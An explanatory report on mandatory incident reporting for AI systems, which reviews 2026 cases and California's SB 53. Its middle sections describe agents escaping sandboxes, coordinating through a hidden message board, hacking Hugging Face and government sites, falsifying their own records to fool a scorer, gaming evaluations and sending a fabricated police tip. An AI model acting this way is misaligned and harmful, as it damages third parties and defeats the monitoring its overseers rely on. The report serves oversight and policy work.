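# Mandatory incident reporting for AI systems that escape containment or behave unexpectedly

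## What is an AI incident-reporting mandate?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). California law already required AI companies to report certain safety incidents, but state officials said this one did not meet the law's threshold, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026).

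An AI incident-reporting mandate is a legal duty on AI developers to tell a public authority when one of their systems escapes the limits set for it, deceives or resists its operators, or causes serious harm. The law must specify who reports, which events count, who receives the report, when it is due and the penalty for not reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The difficulty in the Hugging Face case was the trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable, because California defines a critical safety incident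 narrowly.

The penalty for failing to report an incident is separate from liability for the incident itself. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same break-in, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A company can therefore be sued over an incident that, by the state's own reading, it had no duty to report.

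### The terms these laws use

Most of the laws apply specifically to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training. A since-revoked executive order from President Biden set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) cite in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Companies that train such models are called frontier developers.

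Legislators worry mostly about incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps with little supervision. Developers test agents within technical limits called containment, often in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the outside world. In one case, OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards and escaped containment by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. They did it to cheat on the evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

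Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, limit or stop it. A system can escape containment without this happening. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes the extreme case of loss of control, in which a highly capable system departs from its developer's intentions and carries out a large cyberattack or creates a bioweapon. Writing in March 2025, Ortega called this threat more speculative than the misuse of AI by people.

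*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because of something outside the system's control. A near miss is the third of four stages. The first is a hazard, which is a dangerous capability in a model. The hazard becomes a situation once the model is somewhere it could do damage. The last stage, after the near miss, is a harm event. The paper's example of a near miss is a political deepfake that social media platforms take down before it spreads.

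Where an event falls on that scale depends on which harms one counts. Wei and Heim count damage to property and computer systems, so the Hugging Face break-in was a harm event by their definitions. Someone who counts only deaths and injuries would call it a near miss. Much of the disagreement over what developers should report is about which harms to count.

### Four rules that look similar

**Approval before release.** Under an approval rule, a regulator examines a model before its public release and can refuse to allow it. A reporting duty lets the developer build and release models without permission, but requires it to report when something goes wrong. An approval rule applies at release, while incidents can happen earlier or later. The model mainly responsible in the Hugging Face case was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a rule about release would not have covered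 it. Wei and Heim also point out that some capabilities come to light only after a model is in use, so an examination before release can miss them.

**Publication of safety tests.** California put this duty and the duty to report incidents in the same law, so they are easy to confuse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publish. The complaint did not require anything to have gone wrong with the models. Publication is also meant for everyone, whereas Wei and Heim use "reporting" only for a formal, one-way channel from someone who knows of an incident to a body with oversight, and the public may never see those reports.

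The best-known voluntary incident database is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Volunteers build it from press coverage that members of the public send in. That works for a chatbot that gives bad dieting advice in public, but much less well for an agent that leaves its sandbox and is back under control overnight, because no journalist hears of it. Dixon and Frase add that the database and its main rival, the AIAAIC Repository, classify harm differently, so researchers cannot easily combine the two. Kolt and colleagues note that such databases do not track near misses.

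**Whistleblower protection** shields an employee who goes to the authorities, often against the employer's wishes, whereas a reporting mandate requires the company itself to report. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their study because it exists largely to enforce compliance with the law and mostly collects information about things other than incidents. It can still support a mandate, because if a developer hides an incident it was required to report, a regulator may learn of it only from an employee.

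### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

The term "mandatory reporting" leaves much of a reporting system's design unspecified. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams, and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

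| Dimension | Options | What it decides in the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, accountability | Whether officials use the report to warn other developers or to judge Anthropic |
| Who submits and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator, another agency or a private database | Whether a consular clerk who notices 20 half-empty forms can report too, and to whom |
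| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whether the case belongs in the system at all: nobody broke into anything, so a channel for security breaches alone would not fit |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Whether it matters that no application went through |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Whether Anthropic could lawfully have said nothing |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Whether other developers learn whose model it was |
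| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether anyone inspects Anthropic's test setup, and whether a fine can result |

A company that expects to be fined for an incident has a reason not to report it, but a regulator that promises never to fine anyone gives up much of its power over careless companies. Wei and Heim found that this conflict makes it rare for reporting systems to pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest that a government wanting both may need separate channels. In a similar arrangement, US aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power over airlines.

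In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. A law requiring developers to report every escape from containment, harmful or not, would therefore go further than most existing mandates. GovAI recommends this extension to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends trials of a safe harbour, a legal promise that a prompt and honest report will not be used, or not fully used, against the company that files it. Combining the two makes sense because near misses are the events a company can most easily keep to itself.

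Wei and Heim studied American cases and did no cost-benefit analysis, so they do not claim to show that AI incident reporting is worth its cost. They found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" in the literature and offer their own only as a working definition.

### What existing US law already catches

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when a system escapes containment. Laws that are not specific to AI still require disclosure of some incidents.

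The SEC (2023), the US stock-market regulator, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning roughly that it would matter to an investor. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, compared the loss of millions of files to the loss of a factory in a fire. The definition of an incident is fairly wide. JD Supra, a publisher of legal briefings, quotes it as covering any "unauthorized occurrence" on or conducted through a company's information systems, so an agent that breaks out through its developer's own network might well qualify. But a company may never judge an escape material if it costs the company little, and the rule does not apply to privately held developers.

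Data-breach laws cover private companies too. All 50 states require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add duties for healthcare and finance. Exposure of personal data triggers these duties, but according to Fischer and Presta, most of the rogue-agent attacks reported so far exposed none. Companies also interpret the triggers narrowly. Under state laws that exempted encrypted data, they did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to research by Kesari (2023) cited by Wei and Heim.

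The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a developer that misleads the public about safety, for instance by hiding a known weakness. The agency can act once it learns of the deception, but this power does not require anyone to file a report.

None of these laws covers the visa case, which involved no break-in, no injury and no obvious loss to investors. They are even less likely to apply to a model that lies to its testers inside the laboratory, because nobody outside the company is affected. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company which finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a trigger specific to its industry. The older laws exist to inform people who already have something at stake, such as shareholders or customers whose records have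 leaked. An escape mainly reveals how the next one might happen. Regulators and rival developers could use that knowledge, but none of these laws requires anyone to share it with them.

### Where the idea came from

The proposals of 2024 and 2025 already contained most of the ideas in the current debate. An earlier Chinese regulation, from August 2023, required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. That duty concerns a model's output and has little bearing on whether the model stays contained.

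In March 2024 Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found no significant legislative effort in the United States to set up AI incident reporting. They proposed a hybrid system with mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from professionals and other groups, a channel for ordinary citizens, and an independent board to investigate serious cases. Their general description of an incident required that someone had suffered harm, tangible or intangible, so it would not have covered an agent that escaped but did no damage.

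Kolt and colleagues went further a month later, in a paper whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind. They wanted frontier developers to tell governments about near misses as well as harms, and about evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people. Other developers would receive the safety information only if they contributed their own. They proposed this as a framework for developers to join and left its precise legal form open.

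Ortega, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a legal mandate with a 24-hour deadline and a new trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no national security threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt. This test is attractive for AI because nobody can list every possible failure in advance, but it lets developers write the claims that regulators will later judge them by. Ortega noted that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well, but the proposal as drafted applied only to models already released to the public and would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

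Many other proposals were vaguer. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim examined, 18 did not say whether reporting should be mandatory, and only three addressed all seven of their dimensions. As of July 2025, they counted two jurisdictions that had adopted a mandate for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California and New York had only bills. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, and later signed the narrower law that did not cover the OpenAI hack. State senator Scott Wiener has called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

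## What has gone wrong so far, and how did regulators find out?

In seven incidents in 2026, AI agents did something to an outside organisation's systems or website that nobody had intended. The Hugging Face break-in has the fullest public record. There is no public sign that a government noticed any of the seven first. Officials who found out heard mainly from developers, sometimes months late. The public learned of the incidents from developers, victims, a newspaper and, in one case, a prime minister.

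### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to have no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

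Agents that got stuck found they could leave each other notes in an internal service meant for downloading software. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, later investigated what they did there. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in about five days. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, some after writing in their reasoning that it fell outside their task.

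OpenAI and METR explain the attack a little differently. OpenAI attributes it mostly to cheating, with agents searching for solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the correct flags, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into a real company's servers did not raise their scores.

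The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said in its technical report that the episode did not affect its own customers' data.

The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI's network. The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

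That response was fast counted from 19 July, but much slower counted from the first warning in late May, when an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service and knocked it out, a second investigation found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The technical report says that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

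Under a law whose deadline runs from "discovery", the length of OpenAI's delay depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI took about eight weeks to tell anyone outside the company if an engineer's observation in May counts, but it told Hugging Face the same day if only the understanding reached on 20 July counts. The agents' behaviour had not fitted OpenAI's existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and the company now plans a protocol that defines which model behaviours staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties.

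OpenAI also disclosed the details to the public gradually. Its first statement, on 21 July, did not mention the activity in May and June (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services, and explained that the "pre-release" model in the first version was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI staff described the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published the full report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement.

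METR's investigation is the main outside check on all this, but it was limited. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but admits that its judgment calls during editing were affected by fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

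One of those findings should worry anyone designing a reporting system, because incident reports depend on records of what the agents did. The agents researched ways to falsify these records because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale.

### An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics

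Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 June and records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and into non-public areas of the statistics reporting service for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agent was an internal-only model without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

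OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that it was still under forensic investigation on 24 September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal records.

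OpenAI learned of the breach only after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited a month before notifying the Australian government by email to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. Novaknown counts 84 days from access to notice, which dates the email to 10 September. Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's response.

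Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the response. It acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026) points out in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. By then Albanese had softened, and said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

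Wanting to understand an incident before reporting it is a respectable reason for delay, but during that month OpenAI did not warn the agency running the portal to check its own servers. The unresolved question was whether the agent had written files to one of them.

### Google's and Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests

In May, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set Google's Gemini to work against a fictional company. By mistake, the fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access. As a result, Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google says the model mistook them for part of the test and stopped once it determined that they were real. Google reports no damage, and *Gemini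 hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

Google said it made sure the three companies knew, but gave no date. The public learned on 18 September, when Google confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Fischer and Presta write that Google had waited nearly two months and spoke up only when the newspaper asked for comment, which implies that Google knew by late July. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by then Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

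Google does not consider the episode a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That seems fair based on the facts Google has published, since the model was trying to do the job it had been given, though the distinction makes little difference to the three companies.

Anthropic's case sounds almost the same. Merken and Scarcella report in one sentence that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking skill, but they give no dates and don't describe the damage. The difference is that Anthropic reported the break-ins itself. Kerns says it did so in the summer, before Google's disclosure. Anthropic has also published what Fischer and Presta describe as a comprehensive report on its breakouts.

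### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site, one in May and 19 in August. Either nobody noticed the first application, or somebody did and the test continued unchanged. A fix in May or June could have prevented the other 19.

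On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and then perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages belonged to a site where the public can send the police information about unsolved killings. The model presented itself as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to press reports relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.

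According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police announced it on 9 October and criticised the company for a delay of about two months. They objected partly because of the subject matter, saying that "cases involve real victims, grieving families."

The test deliberately sent the model to live websites, and anyone can fill in a tip form, so nothing escaped containment in this case. A security alarm that detects stolen passwords or blocked connections would not have gone off, which may be why the tip went unnoticed for so long. Anthropic has since revised how it runs its evaluations.

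### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October, agents in an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Epoch AI, the target, published the incident report itself, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which describes three separate events and states that the agents reached no private data.

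As with Gemini, an outside firm ran the test. A reporting duty that falls only on developers would work in such cases only if the tester told the developer promptly or the developer monitored its model closely enough to detect the incident on its own.

### How long everyone took

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Public learned | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; made the link on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days to notice, 1 more to tell, 10 in all until OpenAI's disclosure |
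| OpenAI agent and Medicare statistics | 18 June | Around 10 August | 10 September | 23 September | About 53 days to notice, about 31 more to tell, 97 in all |
| Gemini and three companies | May | By late July | Undated | 18 September | Nearly 2 months from noticing to disclosure, 110 to 140 days in all |
| Claude and three companies | Undated | Undated | Undated | Summer | Unknown |
| Visa applications | 1 in May, 19 in August | Undated | Undated | October | About 5 months for the first, about 2 for the rest |
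| False homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | About 10 weeks to notice, up to 2 more to tell, 83 days in all |
| Agents and Epoch AI's website | October | Undated | Undated | Undated | Unknown |

Some of these dates are inferences. The two Medicare dates come from counting forward the 84 days that Novaknown reports, then back the month that Fischer and Presta report. The Google date comes from Fischer and Presta's phrase "nearly two months".

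In the three cases where both delays can be worked out, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell the affected party about it. The clearest example is the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic took roughly ten weeks to notice and then at most two weeks to disclose to the affected party. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied to all three cases, OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case but met it in the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic would probably have met it in the Philadelphia case. To shorten the first delay, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

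### Why so many of these happened in testing

All seven incidents arose during training or testing rather than customer use, partly because developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do without them. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

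But testing is also where developers keep detailed records and review them after a scare. If an agent filed a false tip while working for a customer, the traces would be in that customer's account, mixed in with an enormous amount of ordinary use. We can't tell from the seven cases how often that happens.

None of the seven incidents injured anyone, and only the Hugging Face attack involved a large theft of private material. This was partly luck. The visa applications were incomplete and the homicide tip seems to have produced no leads, but the model had no control over what officials would do with either.

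### The incidents that companies did not announce

Transluce, an outside research organisation, found more cases by searching the public records of a web-security service for traces of AI agents. Its report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), came out on the day of Albanese's speech and describes three attempts to hack public data providers. The targets included the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a different agency from the one whose portal the OpenAI agent had entered two or three days earlier. The report links at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents and finds that it began by 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face attack.

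A week later the team reported failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents aggressively probed sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states. The team found no case in that data of an agent obtaining non-public information. Attribution is harder for outside researchers than for a developer with its own logs, and the team grades its evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

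OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board, at one point impersonating an administrator. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. Moody also describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, where agents created fake human identities during a cybersecurity test. The institute disclosed that incident itself in a published report.

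Other cases have received much less attention. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, the company said it had paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation.

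The seven incidents are those that somebody chose to publish or failed to keep secret, so counting them is a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic accounts for three, but it reported all three itself. A company that searched its logs less carefully, or didn't disclose what it found, would look safer.

Fischer and Presta mention only one report to an AI regulator, which OpenAI made to the European Union's AI Office about Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to make it. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

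## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Only California's SB 53 was in force during the incidents of 2026. It took effect on 1 January that year, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in the other two states, so the law's wording matters outside California too.

### Who has to report in California

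The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the reporting duty on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The model doesn't have to be on sale. The state's reporting form must include a field for whether the incident involved internal use, so a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face case would qualify if its training passed the threshold.

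A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is the same for smaller companies that trained a model above the threshold, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, omits this distinction and describes the whole law as applying only to companies above the revenue line.

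SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, said that a model below the frontier had already been involved in the company's own break-ins, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She suggested reconsidering the threshold because less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

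### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is reportable if it fits any one of four categories.

| Category | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
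| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, which could happen months later and be hard to trace back to the theft. The act's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, under which property damage is enough.

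**Catastrophe** covers three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and evading the control of its developer or user. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the final text is stricter on this point.

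Under the enacted text, a developer must report a **loss of control** that injures even one person. If an agent that its developer could no longer stop shut down hospital equipment and hurt a patient, the developer would have to report it. This threshold is much lower than public discussion of the law suggests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. The statute does not define "loss of control". John Lindsay of OpenAI told the same hearing that the term has technical and legal meanings, and that whether an incident qualifies depends on factors such as whether humans could contain the model's actions.

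**Deception** is the only category that can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", so deceiving anyone else does not count. The false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police would not qualify for that reason. The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately test whether their models will lie to them, and without it they would have to report to the state every test in which the model did.

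The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. Under the act's definition of catastrophic risk, a developer that catches a model lying must judge whether the lie makes an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The act gives no method for judging this. The developer decides first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the question arose.

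The legislature narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee called the bill "very light-touch".

### Deadlines, confidentiality and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

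The 24-hour rule is a weak early warning system because in most cases it can warn of further victims only after somebody has already been hurt. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control is not one until it has killed or injured somebody. If an agent were loose in a water company's network and seemed likely to hurt people the next day, neither deadline would have started to run unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

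California receives reports through an online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can use it too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. Few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may struggle to write a summary that is both informative and anonymous.

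Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to determine whether a company reports an embarrassing incident, although a public lawsuit might.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither explained which part of the definition the incident failed to meet, but three of the four categories are easy to rule out.

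The agents stole credentials, code and test data but injured nobody. The model-weights and loss-of-control categories both require an injury, so neither applies, although many people would call the episode a loss of control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct listed under catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

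It is harder to tell whether the deception category applies. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably does not settle the question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

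Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw evades a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. But METR found that the agents had also falsified some of their own records to mislead a scorer. Whether that met the definition depends on whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting the developer's "monitoring", and whether small falsifications, made while hundreds of agents were attacking another company, show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably answer no to both questions. Answering yes seems at least as natural, since the law is meant to give the state early evidence of dangerous behaviour.

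Snow spoke on 10 August, before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports late that month, so he may not have known about the falsified records. In September the office was still defending the law's limits. By December the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was more cautious. Its page on a bill to amend SB 53, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether the attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. Snow's remark shows how the agency that receives the reports understands the law, but it does not bind the attorney general or a court.

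In July, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. But in September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the incident because it had several triggers. He also said that the critics who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been proved wrong. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being seen as right from the start, but his comparison was also unfavourable to SB 53, his own compromise.

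### How many reports has California received?

The number of reports submitted through the portal is not public. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, then turned to the threshold without giving a number. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

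Even a count of zero would show little about whether companies complied. None of the publicly known incidents of 2026 clearly required a report, so an honest company and one hiding something could both have filed nothing. Snow told the hearing that the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures. Bauer-Kahan thought those disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

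After the summer's incidents, the office briefed developers on their duties under SB 53. In August, seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing procedures for handling serious reports.

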